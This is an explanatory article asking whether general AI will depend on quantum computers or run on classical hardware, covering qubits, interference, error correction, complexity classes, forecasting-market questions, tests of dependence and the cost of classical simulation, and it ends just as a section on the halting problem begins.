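# Will general AI depend on quantum computers or run on classical ones?

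## How classical and quantum computers work, and what AI runs on today

General AI is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Today's large AI models run on classical computers, which compute with bits that are always either 0 or 1. Quantum computers compute by controlling superposition, interference and entanglement, three effects of quantum physics. Some researchers expect classical chips to be enough for general AI, others expect advanced AI to run partly on quantum processors, and a few hold that a mind cannot work without quantum processes.

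Ordinary chips obey quantum mechanics, as all matter does. But a laptop is not a quantum computer, as Mermin (2003) points out in *Lecture Notes on Quantum Computation*, because a quantum computer has to exploit certain changes in its internal state that occur only under very special conditions. Chipmakers go to great lengths to suppress quantum effects so that their bits behave classically, according to de Wolf's lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019, last revised August 2026).

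### The arithmetic of present AI

A large language model is stored as numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. A big model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. To process text, the computer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to the result, and passes the new vector to the next layer, which does much the same with another matrix. Other steps let the tokens influence one another, and these also consist largely of matrix multiplication. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the computer usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

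Running a trained model is called inference. In the simplest designs, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the count.

Training happens earlier and sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on existing text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes around 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

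Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because the sums in a matrix multiplication do not depend on each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once. Companies link many thousands of GPUs, or similar chips such as Google's TPUs, to train one model. The numbers can have low precision, often 16 bits or fewer, and moving them between memory and the arithmetic units can take more time than the arithmetic itself. The bits have definite values at every moment, even when the final step selects a token at random.

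### One qubit, sent twice through the same gate

A coin under a cup needs two numbers to describe it, the probability of heads and the probability of tails. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, also needs two numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. These numbers are called amplitudes, and unlike probabilities they can be negative or complex. If the amplitudes are a and b, a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and these two probabilities must add up to 1. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, describes a qubit with amplitudes (1 + 2i)/3 and −2/3, which gives 0 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. A qubit with two non-zero amplitudes is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measurement ends the superposition and leaves the qubit as either 0 or 1, and no one can recover the old amplitudes.

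Before that final measurement, the computer changes the amplitudes with gates, which are operations on one, two or three qubits at a time. A gate must keep the total probability at 1 and is always reversible.

The Hadamard gate turns a qubit's amplitudes (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). A qubit that starts as a definite 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). One pass through the gate changes them to (1/√2, 1/√2), and measuring the qubit at this point would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the qubit instead goes through the gate again before it is measured, its amplitudes return to (1, 0), and the result is 0 every time.

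The four paths that the qubit's value can take explain why. The amplitude of a path is the product of the amplitudes of its steps. Each step has an amplitude of 1/√2, except the step from 1 to 1, which has an amplitude of −1/√2. The right-hand column shows the result of replacing each gate with a coin flip.

| Path | Amplitude with two Hadamard gates | Probability with two coin flips |
|---|---|---|
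| 0 → 0 → 0 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The amplitudes of the paths that end in 0 add up to 1, while those of the paths that end in 1 cancel through interference, so that outcome never occurs. Coin flips can't produce this effect because probabilities are never negative. Probabilities can reinforce each other, as the course page *Interference* explains, but never cancel.

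If someone measures the qubit between the two gates, it becomes a definite 0 or 1, the second gate puts it back into a superposition of 0 and 1, and the final result is random. Interference occurs only if nothing records the intermediate value, which is the main reason quantum computers are hard to build.

### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Gates that act on two qubits can entangle them. For example, two qubits start at 0, a Hadamard gate acts on the first, and another gate then flips the second if the first is 1. The pair now has equal amplitudes for 00 and 11 and none for 01 or 10, and neither qubit has a state of its own. Measuring one gives a random bit, and measuring the other gives the same bit, however far apart they are.

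De Wolf points out that a full description of n coins that may influence each other takes 2ⁿ numbers, just as a description of n qubits does, so the number 2ⁿ alone doesn't explain a quantum computer's power. The difference is that the amplitudes describing qubits can cancel each other out, while the coins' probabilities can't.

A quantum circuit that computes a function f can act once on a superposition of all inputs, and the resulting state contains f(z) for every input z. Measuring that state, however, returns only one random z and its f(z). For example, f(z) could be 1 if the 20-bit code z opens a certain lock, and 0 otherwise. After one run, the superposition contains the right code along with 1,048,575 wrong ones, and the chance of measuring the right one is the same as that of guessing it blindly. The common description of a quantum computer as trying all answers in parallel is therefore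 only partly true. Artur Ekert, a cryptography expert at Oxford, used a version of it in Scientific American's *What's a quantum computer good for, anyway?* in June 2026, saying that such a machine can "cover all possible computational paths at the same time".

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, wrote in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* that the fundamental misstep of popular accounts is to say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. A useful quantum algorithm has to arrange the gates so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right answer add up, without knowing the right answer beforehand. In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring whole numbers by exploiting a repeating pattern hidden in the problem. With no pattern to exploit, the gain is much smaller. To open a lock with a million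 possible combinations, the best quantum search needs about a thousand steps, while a classical search needs up to a million. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm for this kind of blind search can do substantially better.

Measurement also limits how much stored information can be read out of qubits. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (Drucker and de Wolf, 2009) describes a theorem by Alexander Holevo, which shows that no measurement on n qubits can yield more than n bits about the data encoded in them. (If sender and receiver already share entangled qubits, the limit is 2n.) A single qubit can encode two bits so that either can be recovered with 85% success, but reading one generally disturbs the other. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, as many numbers as a very large AI model has parameters, but measuring the qubits gives only forty bits.

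### Noise and error correction

A qubit can also be measured by accident. A stray electric field or a warm object nearby can pick up a trace of its value, which disturbs the amplitudes as the measurement did in the Hadamard example. This is called decoherence. The gates are imperfect too. Henrik Dreyer of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum told Scientific American that the best chips had error rates slightly below one in a thousand. At exactly one in a thousand, a run of 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and a run of 10,000 has about one chance in 22,000. In Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a talk from December 2025, the physicist John Preskill estimated that the machines of that time could run thousands of two-qubit gates per computation, and that a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would need billions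 or trillions.

Error correction is the way to close that gap. A classical computer can store each bit three times and take the majority value. If each copy flips with a probability of 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. This method doesn't work directly for qubits because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit, measuring a qubit to check it destroys its superposition, and a qubit's amplitudes can drift by any amount, whereas a bit can only flip.

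Shor's nine-qubit code gets around all of these. It spreads one logical qubit, the one the algorithm works with, over an entangled state of nine physical qubits in three blocks of three. The machine then measures whether one qubit in a block disagrees with its neighbours and whether the sign of one block differs from that of the others, without measuring the values themselves. These comparisons locate the error but reveal nothing about the logical qubit's amplitudes. The continuous drift can be corrected too, because every error on a single qubit is a combination of no change, a flipped value, a flipped sign, or both flips together. Measuring the comparisons forces the error into one of these forms, which a gate can then undo.

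The extra qubits and operations can fail as well, so error correction might add more errors than it removes. By the threshold theorem, nesting codes inside codes can make the logical error rate arbitrarily low if the error rate per operation is below a certain constant and errors on different qubits are not too strongly correlated. The machine can then compute reliably for as long as the task requires, and is called fault-tolerant. De Wolf puts the best rigorous values for the threshold at around 0.1%, with numerical evidence that even a few percent might be tolerable, and sees no fundamental obstacle to large machines, only "an extremely hard engineering problem". Quanta Magazine estimates that each logical qubit requires dozens or even thousands of physical ones, so a machine's qubit count is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it refers to.

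### What each kind of machine can solve efficiently

Even a perfect quantum computer would be faster only at some tasks. To compare the two kinds of computer, computer scientists look at how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. They call a problem efficiently solvable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer with access to random bits can solve efficiently, with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. The one-in-three limit is a convention, since repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one wants. Because these classes describe how the number of steps grows, not how long a computation takes, a quantum computer may well be slower and more expensive than a laptop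 on small inputs, even for a problem it solves faster on large ones.

Everything in BPP is also in BQP, because quantum gates can carry out any classical logic and a Hadamard gate can supply the coin flips. A quantum computer could in principle run one of today's language models step by step, but this would bring no advantage. A classical computer can also simulate any quantum circuit, finding the outcome probabilities by adding up the amplitudes of all the paths, as in the table above. It needs only a modest amount of memory because it can take the paths one at a time, but the number of paths grows exponentially, and so does the running time. Given unlimited time, classical computers could therefore solve any problem that quantum computers can.

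Most theorists believe that BQP is larger than BPP. Their standard example is factoring, which Shor's algorithm does efficiently and for which no one knows an efficient classical method. This is not a proof, and classical algorithms have caught up with supposed quantum speedups several times. A proof would also settle whether some problems that need little memory must take a very long time, which has been one of the main open problems in computer science since the 1960s. Researchers still treat the difference between BQP and BPP as a conjecture. For example, the conclusions in *Succinct Infinite-Horizon Lyapunov and LQR Value Problems Are BQP-Complete* (November 2026) about what classical computers cannot do are conditional on it.

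In the same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model. The result shows that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about an enormous table of random bits cannot get by with dramatically fewer look-ups than a classical one, for most such tables. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that this rules out only a kind of speedup that most experts had never expected. It leaves Shor's algorithm and the simulation of physics and chemistry untouched, he replied to commentators who took it as the end of quantum advantage. The result does make it harder to prove a gap between quantum and classical machines by one route. Theorists had hoped to prove a gap first in the artificial setting of random tables, but *Proof of the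 Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter, Strassle and colleagues, 2026) explains that this would now require proving one in the ordinary setting as well.

### Three questions about AI hardware

A forecast that AI will "depend on" quantum computers may be about the first general AI, in which case the outcome depends on what engineers can build in time and at what cost. It may be about later AI, since a system that starts out on classical chips could eventually pass some of its work to quantum processors. Or it may be about what any AI must have, which is the much stronger claim that no practical classical machine could ever do the intellectual work that people do.

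The first general AI could run on classical chips and its successors could use quantum processors for chemistry, but neither fact would show that intelligence requires quantum processors. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one given enough time, so anyone who claims that general AI requires quantum hardware has to argue either that the simulation would be hopelessly slow for the tasks that matter, or that a mind does something that no computer of either kind can do.

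## What should count as a quantum computer in a forecast

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on questions about the future, and the price of each answer serves as its probability. In December 2025, the probabilities in Manifold's *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer* were 70% for a classical computer, 13% for a quantum computer, 15% for "Other", and 1.4% for superintelligence being impossible or very unlikely. Only 19 people had traded, so one or two new bettors could have shifted these figures considerably. The question also sets a higher bar than general AI, because superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human.

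The market's definitions and closing date make its odds harder to interpret. The question's author defined a classical computer as one with GPUs or a von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from the same memory. "Other" covers DNA computers, chips modelled on the brain, and hybrids of classical and quantum hardware. One commenter wanted a separate answer for hybrids, but the author could no longer add one, so nobody can tell how much of the 15% is for hybrids. The market also closes in 2030 at the latest, possibly before any superintelligence exists, and bettors have to guess what the author would do in that case.

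Another commenter objected, when the quantum answer still stood at 34%, that quantum computers are not general-purpose machines and so the chance was zero. In theory they are general-purpose, because quantum gates can carry out any classical computation, though perhaps not at a useful speed. But the objection has some force in practice, because the quantum processor in any realistic design relies on classical computers to prepare its input and process its output, as the 2022 version of *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* points out. The processor will probably end up as a specialised module, much like a GPU. Hardly anyone expects to build a quantum computer if the term means a machine that does no classical computing.

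The commenter who had asked about hybrids suggested a looser definition, in which a significant portion of the "intelligence computation" uses quantum methods, but saw no clear place to draw the line. A quantum machine needs plenty of classical support, and a classical machine might run a few operations on a quantum subsystem. Two bettors could expect the same machine, a huge GPU cluster with a small quantum processor for one or two algorithms, and one could bet on "Classical" and the other on "Other".

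A second market shows how much the wording can matter. In November 2024, with 28 traders, Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible* had odds of 94% that this AGI "Runs entirely on silicon-based non-quantum machines". AGI here means the first publicly available AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Much of the gap between 94% and 70% may come from this easier test, which an AI would probably pass sooner. The answer options also differ, since an AI on brain-like silicon chips would count as "Other" in the first market and as a yes in the second.

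### Which machines deserve the name

Six kinds of technology have some claim to the word "quantum".

| Kind | How it works | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant gate machine | Applies gates to error-corrected logical qubits, and can run any quantum algorithm | Yes |
| Noisy gate machine | Applies the same gates to physical qubits, so errors limit the length of a computation | Yes |
| Quantum annealer | Guides qubits towards a low-energy arrangement that represents a good solution | Yes, as a special-purpose machine |
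| Analog quantum simulator | Makes one controllable quantum system imitate another, such as a material | Yes, when it computes something for the AI |
| Quantum-inspired software | Uses mathematics from quantum physics on classical chips | No |
| Ordinary chip | Has transistors that rely on quantum physics, but computes on definite bits | No |

Gate machines are universal, so with enough reliable qubits they could carry out any quantum computation. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) recounts how David Deutsch formalised this idea in 1985 by extending Alan Turing's model of a general-purpose computer. Non-universal machines handle only some problems, but *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* (2025) counts them as quantum computers because they may still beat classical machines at those problems.

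Annealers are the best-known non-universal type. The user describes a problem by choosing numbers hᵢ and Jᵢⱼ in an energy formula, E = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where each sᵢ is the final value of one qubit, written as +1 or −1. Suppose three people who all dislike each other must share two rooms, and each qubit's value represents one person's room. Setting every J to 1 and every h to 0 gives an energy of 3 if all three share a room and −1 if one gets a room alone. The annealer starts with each qubit in an equal superposition and gradually turns on the energy terms while weakening the field that maintained the superposition. If the change is slow enough and there is little noise, the qubits end in an arrangement with the lowest energy, which here puts two people in one room and one in the other.

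D-Wave's annealers have more than 5,000 qubits, according to *Quantum Computing for Large-scale Network Optimization* (2025), but they have narrower uses than gate machines. This is another reason not to compare machines by qubit count alone. Annealing as practised does not appear to be universal, and *Quantum Computer Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2019) describes a debate over whether it offers any advantage over classical computing. A related method, adiabatic computing, can be universal in certain cases.

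*Systematic benchmarking of quantum computers* (2025) also lists random-sampling devices, which it compares to a Galton board, the toy in which balls bounce off pegs into bins. The devices produce random outcomes whose probabilities depend on interference, and may be hard for a classical computer to imitate. They should count if an AI uses the samples for its work. A device that only measures a qubit to get a random bit should not count, because an ordinary random-number generator would work as well for uses such as picking a language model's next token.

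Official definitions vary in breadth. The US Treasury's *Quantum computer* (2024) covers any computer whose computations "harness the collective properties of quantum states", which is broad enough to include annealers and noisy machines. American export controls add performance thresholds. One category in Base's *ECCN 4A906*, a copy of the relevant entry, covers machines with 34 to 99 working, connected qubits and an error rate of at most one in 10,000 for the gate that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. These thresholds determine which machines need export controls, so a machine that falls short of them is still a quantum computer.

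*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) reserves the term "quantum computer" for fault-tolerant machines with more than 1,000 logical qubits. That threshold suits a paper about the dangers of large quantum speedups, but in a forecast about AI hardware it would mean counting the first general AI as classical even if it could not work without a processor of 500 logical qubits. The paper also requires the algorithm itself to rely on effects such as superposition and entanglement. That requirement is more useful here, and it excludes laptops and GPUs.

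It also excludes quantum-inspired software, which the consultancy Gartner (2026) describes as classical algorithms that borrow ideas from quantum mechanics and run on conventional hardware. Such software may be valuable, but its success would be evidence that classical chips suffice. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, said that vendors who offer "quantum AI" usually mean quantum-inspired software or a hybrid. The label could become even looser. Pure marketing counts under the rules of Manifold's *In what year will mainstream personal computers first be advertised as "quantum"?*, even if the computers are not quantum.

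It therefore makes sense to define "quantum computer" broadly, including noisy and special-purpose machines, and to define "depend" more strictly. A forecaster can then ask separately whether the AI uses any quantum machine, which kind it uses, and what would happen without it.

### Grades of dependence

In the strongest sense, an AI needs a quantum computer if no classical machine could do its work, even with unlimited time and memory. No AI needs a quantum computer in this sense, because a classical machine with enough time and memory can simulate a quantum one. A slightly weaker claim is that the time or memory required would grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic classical machine could do the work. *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* sets out conditions under which this might hold for some predictions about quantum systems, even for a classical model with training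 data.

An AI might also need a quantum computer because running it on a classical one would be impractical. For deep learning, *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) tracks the problem sizes at which using a quantum computer is both feasible and preferable to running a given classical algorithm. A problem may be too big for the available qubits, or so small that a GPU finishes first. Both limits move as hardware improves, and a better classical algorithm can remove the quantum advantage. Any claim that an AI needs a quantum computer in practice should therefore include a date and the classical method used for comparison.

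Gartner defines quantum AI as techniques that must run on quantum hardware to achieve a claimed advantage in performance, cost or capability. This is a reasonable definition of a product category, but it is too broad as a test of dependence. An AI that saves 5% of its electricity by using a quantum processor benefits from the processor but could run without it.

Other links between AI and quantum computers depend on when the quantum computer does its work:

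- **Training only.** A quantum processor might help find a model's parameters, which are then ordinary numbers that anyone can copy to GPUs. The finished model would run without quantum hardware, although nobody might have been able to make it otherwise.
- **An outside tool.** A classical AI might send a chemistry problem to a quantum computer and read the answer, as a human chemist could. The chemist's ability to think does not depend on that computer.
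- **Design.** Engineers might use a quantum computer to find a material for better classical chips. The AI would owe something to quantum computing, but none of its hardware would be quantum.

People who say that AI will depend on quantum computers may mean any of these. The design case is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative about what the AI runs on. If it counted, a forecast could come true because of one useful simulation in a materials laboratory.

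### Four ways to test for dependence

To test whether an AI depends on its quantum processor, engineers can replace the processor with the best classical hardware and software available, retrain the model if necessary, and check whether it can still do the same work. The replacement need not reproduce the quantum processor's internal states or exact outputs, as long as the whole system performs as well. This is a better test than simply removing the processor, which is more direct but wouldn't show whether a classical substitute could do the job. A GPU cluster would also stop without its cooling pumps, even though the pumps are replaceable.

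If the engineers fail to find a classical substitute, one may still exist, so the substitution test needs a deadline and an incentive for them to look hard.

Quantum gates and GPU operations are not comparable units, so the quantum part's share of all operations is a less objective measure than it seems. IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric* describes Blue Jay, a machine planned for 2033 or later that would run circuits of a billion gates on up to 2,000 qubits. A simple model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 billion operations to produce a single token. One full Blue Jay circuit would add only half a percent to that count, even if the circuit solved a problem that no classical computer could solve in a century.

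Energy use at least has the same unit for quantum and classical machines. IBM expects Blue Jay to draw 2 megawatts, which would be about 2% of the total if it worked alongside a 100-megawatt data centre. But this share wouldn't show how much the system depends on the quantum machine, which might draw a lot of power only because it is inefficient, or draw little while performing an essential step. Forecasters would also have to decide whether the quantum share should include the refrigerators and classical control electronics.

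Spending on quantum hardware doesn't reliably show that an AI depends on it, because buyers pay for experiments and prestige as well as for components they think are worth the money. Gartner warns that boards afraid of missing out on quantum computing may divert money from AI to research that can't pay off before 2030. A company could spend a third of its AI budget on such research and still have an AI that runs just as well without the quantum hardware.

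Shares of operations, energy or money can describe how large the quantum part is. Only substitution tests whether the AI depends on it.

### Classical and quantum algorithms on either kind of hardware

In *Quantum AGI*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) divide possible AGIs into four types, based on whether the algorithm and the hardware are each classical or quantum. CAGI and QAGI stand for AGIs with classical and quantum algorithms, and CS and QS stand for classical and quantum substrates, meaning hardware.

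| | Classical hardware | Quantum hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Classical algorithm** | CS-CAGI: for example, a language model on GPUs that reached general ability | QS-CAGI: the same model, run on qubits |
| **Quantum algorithm** | CS-QAGI: a quantum agent simulated on classical chips | QS-QAGI: an agent with both quantum hardware and quantum algorithms |

Only a QS-QAGI could depend on quantum hardware under the substitution test. A QS-CAGI runs an algorithm that classical chips can also run, probably faster and for less money. A CS-QAGI runs on classical chips, so if it works at an acceptable cost, quantum hardware is unnecessary. Small experiments already come close to a QS-CAGI. The University of Maryland's physics department (UMD Physics, 2026) reports that researchers ran a simple neural network on several quantum computers. This shows that quantum hardware can run a form of classical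 AI, but gives no reason to think that AI needs it.

Perrier and Bennett mainly examine how a QS-QAGI would differ from a classical agent. Their classical example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gives each environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI can't be computed exactly, but it shows that a classical agent relies on being able to store its whole history, copy it to a scratch memory, and try out different plans on the copy.

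A fully quantum agent could not perfectly copy a memory held in an unknown quantum state, and reading the memory would generally change it. Perrier and Bennett add that current qubits hold their states for microseconds to milliseconds, much less time than an agent usually needs to interact with its surroundings, so a lasting quantum memory would need error correction.

These limits follow from standard quantum theory, but they apply in full only to an agent that keeps its knowledge in quantum states. Perrier and Bennett also describe an agent that learns by adjusting classical parameters, which it encodes in quantum states again when needed. Those parameters are ordinary numbers, so engineers can copy, back up and inspect them as they would any other model's. An AI with quantum processors might avoid most of the problems of a quantum memory by learning this way.

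Classifying an agent as one of the four types does not establish whether its work depends on a quantum computer. An agent could run a quantum algorithm on quantum hardware even though a very different classical agent could do the same work at lower cost. The scheme also has no separate type for hybrids, although Perrier and Bennett allow for agents with both classical and quantum components. It is most useful for describing what someone has built, and the substitution test is still needed to find out whether it had to be built that way.

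### What a 60% chance of quantum-enhanced machine learning means

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines its users' probabilities into a community prediction. In November 2025, the community prediction for isinlor's *Quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040?* (2022) was 60%, from 97 forecasters. An earlier prediction, from 81 forecasters, was 62%. The question opened in February 2022 and closes at the end of 2039.

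The 60% forecast is the probability that quantum-enhanced machine learning will meet the question's standard before 2040. The term usually means using quantum algorithms to analyse classical data, such as photographs or text, according to the encyclopedia article *Quantum machine learning*. Often, a classical program sends its hardest subroutines to a quantum device. *Benchmarking quantum machine learning kernel training for classification tasks* (2025) calls the technique's practical usefulness an open question, particularly beyond specially constructed toy problems. How much the forecast implies about usefulness depends on how large an improvement the standard requires and which classical methods serve as the comparison.

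The question is not about general AI. Quantum processors could improve one kind of image classification in 2038 while every general AI ran on GPUs, and general AI could also arrive on classical chips years before the question closes. The 60% is therefore compatible with both the 94% for an AGI on non-quantum machines and Gartner's forecast that no company will run AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. Quoting the Metaculus figure as the chance that AI will depend on quantum computers changes the event, the date and the required degree of dependence.

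### A rule for settling the forecast

Two earlier questions about AI hardware contain useful wording. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses a Metaculus definition that requires the AI to be "a single unified software system", which helps to separate the AI from the services it calls. In Manifold's *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?*, the author explains that the question is meant to test whether governments could control AI by controlling the supply of hardware, and asks that doubtful cases be decided according to that purpose.

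A rule for whether the first general AI depends on quantum computers could read:

1. The AI is the first single, unified software system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as shown by tests chosen in advance. Its hardware is whatever runs that system during the tests. A separate service that the AI consults on particular problems is an outside tool.
2. A quantum computer is a programmable device that computes by controlling superposition, interference or entanglement. Noisy machines, annealers and analog simulators count. Ordinary chips, quantum-inspired software, classical simulations of qubits and random-number generators do not.
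3. The AI uses a quantum computer if one forms part of its hardware. It depends on one if every replacement without a quantum computer fails the tests, even with ten times the original cost and ten times the original time.
4. Judges answer for running and training separately. Training includes producing data for it. Design work on the AI or its chips does not count.
5. An independent panel decides one year after the AI's announcement, and anyone may propose a replacement until then. If the evidence is insufficient, the panel records the use and leaves dependence undecided.
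6. In doubtful cases, the panel considers whether developers could have built a general AI at a practical cost without quantum computers.

The factor could reasonably be a hundred instead of ten. It has to be large enough that a modest saving does not count as needing a quantum computer, and forecasters have to know it before they bet. The one-year delay gives classical programmers time to respond but is short enough that a discovery decades later could not change the result.

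Four imagined systems show how the rule would work. For each system, the last column gives the most natural answer in Manifold's superintelligence market if that system were the first superintelligence.

| System | Running | Training | Manifold's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model that calls a quantum chemistry service | Classical | Classical | Classical |
| Classical model trained on quantum-generated data | Classical | Uses quantum; may depend on it | Classical |
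| Model with one quantum layer | Uses quantum; may depend on it | Uses quantum; may depend on it | Other |
| Quantum machine controlled by GPUs | Uses quantum; may depend on it | Depends on how developers trained it | Quantum or Other |

The chemistry service is an outside tool because the model can plan, write and reason without it. The result would be less clear if the qualifying tests included chemistry problems that only a quantum computer could solve. But people cannot solve those problems unaided either, so they do not belong in a test of the intellectual work that people do.

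For the second system, the panel would ask whether the developers could have obtained suitable data from classical simulations or laboratory measurements, perhaps at several times the cost. If neither source could have produced a model that passed the tests within the limits, training depended on a quantum computer, even though the finished model would run on classical chips. How often quantum-generated data would be irreplaceable is a separate question that depends on which tasks classical machines cannot do.

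Small models with quantum layers already exist. *Quantum Vision Transformers* describes image classifiers with trainable quantum layers that multiply data by orthogonal matrices, which preserve a vector's length. In simulations on medical images, they performed competitively with classical models, even with fewer parameters, and the researchers also ran experiments on superconducting quantum computers. Replacing the quantum layers with classical computation is easy at that size, because multiplying a vector of 4,000 numbers by such a matrix takes a GPU about 16 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of a large language model's work on one token. A future layer might entangle too many qubits for a classical computer to simulate. Even then, the panel could replace it with an ordinary layer, retrain the model, and find that the model still passed the tests.

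In the fourth system, GPUs might calibrate the qubits and work out which errors to correct, while the quantum processor did most of the AI's computing. The machine would stop without its GPUs, but that does not make the AI classical, because every practical quantum computer needs classical control. The panel would have to look at what the qubits were computing. If they were running an ordinary neural network, the developers could move it to GPUs, so the AI would not depend on quantum hardware even though it ran mostly on it. If they were running a quantum algorithm and no replacement passed the tests within the cost and time limits, the AI would depend on both quantum and classical computers.

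## The view that general AI will run on classical computers

Two arguments support the view that general AI will run on classical computers. The first is that classical chips are sufficient. With enough time and memory, a classical computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, and nobody has found a part of human thinking that needs quantum speed. The second is that general AI will probably exist before a quantum computer could contribute much to it, because AI on classical chips already does difficult intellectual work, while quantum computers are only beginning to run short programs on error-corrected qubits.

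Either argument can succeed if the other fails. Classical chips could be sufficient, for example, even if large quantum computers went on sale tomorrow.

### What it costs to simulate a quantum computer

The most direct simulation stores every amplitude and updates them all gate by gate. An amplitude normally takes 16 bytes, eight for its real part and eight for its imaginary part, so n qubits need 16 × 2ⁿ bytes, and each extra qubit doubles the memory required. A simulator from the Jülich research centre in Germany needs slightly more than this, according to *Benchmarking Supercomputers with the Jülich Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* (2019).

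Jülich's supercomputer JUPITER has about 24,000 chips. According to the figures in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025), each chip can use about 137 GB to store the amplitudes of the simulated quantum state, for a total of about 3.3 million GB.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory | Machine that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 GB | A good laptop |
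| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 18 million GB | Five or six JUPITERs |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²² GB | About six quadrillion JUPITERs |

Storing each amplitude less precisely saves some memory. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one of JUPITER's chips can hold 34 qubits at 8 bytes per amplitude. An earlier version of the Jülich simulator could store an amplitude in 2 bytes, which would reduce the 50-qubit figure to about 2.3 million GB, and the Jülich researchers have simulated 50 qubits on JUPITER. But going from 16 bytes to 2 makes room for only three more qubits, and 100 qubits would still need far too much memory. For Starling, the 200-qubit machine that IBM plans for 2029, Tom's Hardware reported that storing the state would take more than 10⁴⁸ of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The 16-byte formula gives a figure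 closer to 10⁴⁶.

These requirements apply to one method, and a circuit with a convenient structure can take far fewer resources to simulate. In 2026, IBM and its partners published an experiment on 70 qubits arranged in a line, with 70 layers of gates between neighbours. Storing all the amplitudes would take about 2 × 10¹³ GB. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) needed only 275 GB for their largest table.

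Each pair of neighbours shares a gate in only half of the layers, so at most 35 gates connect any qubit to the next, and each gate only doubles the number of cases to track between them. This let Manabe and colleagues replace a table of 2⁷⁰ entries with one of 2³⁵ by working along the line from the first qubit to the last, instead of following all 70 qubits forward in time. On 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs, they computed the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes. The quantum computer had taken 16.1 minutes to produce those outputs, and they estimate that their GPUs could generate samples of the same quality in about 11 minutes.

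IBM's team then revised the experiment so that 64 qubits form a ring, as Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. A sweep around a ring must track two gaps at once, which roughly squares the size of the table. Manabe and colleagues judge the new circuit impractical to simulate with their methods, while Martiel and colleagues expect better algorithms and hardware to change the time a simulation takes. Classical methods have already cut the computation needed to match Google's 53-qubit experiment of 2019 by orders of magnitude, according to *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026).

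An ordinary AI model avoids this overhead because it has no quantum amplitudes to store. A classical computer would need to simulate a quantum one only if the model used a quantum algorithm. Anyone who claims that classical computers are enough in practice, as well as in principle, therefore has to argue that general AI doesn't need quantum algorithms that would be impractically slow to simulate.

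The best evidence for this view is the human brain. If the brain works through ordinary chemistry and electrical signals, as most neuroscientists believe but Roger Penrose and some others dispute, then general intelligence already exists without anything like a quantum computer. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, or connections between cells, and the JUPITER supercomputer could store about 33 bytes for each. Nobody knows exactly what those bytes would have to record or how fast a machine would have to update them. Still, the storage problem is far smaller than that of recording the state of 100 qubits.

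### Why quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of rules and unlimited memory. Turing proved that there are problems no such machine can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Hypercomputation means solving the halting problem or computing any other function that no Turing machine can compute.

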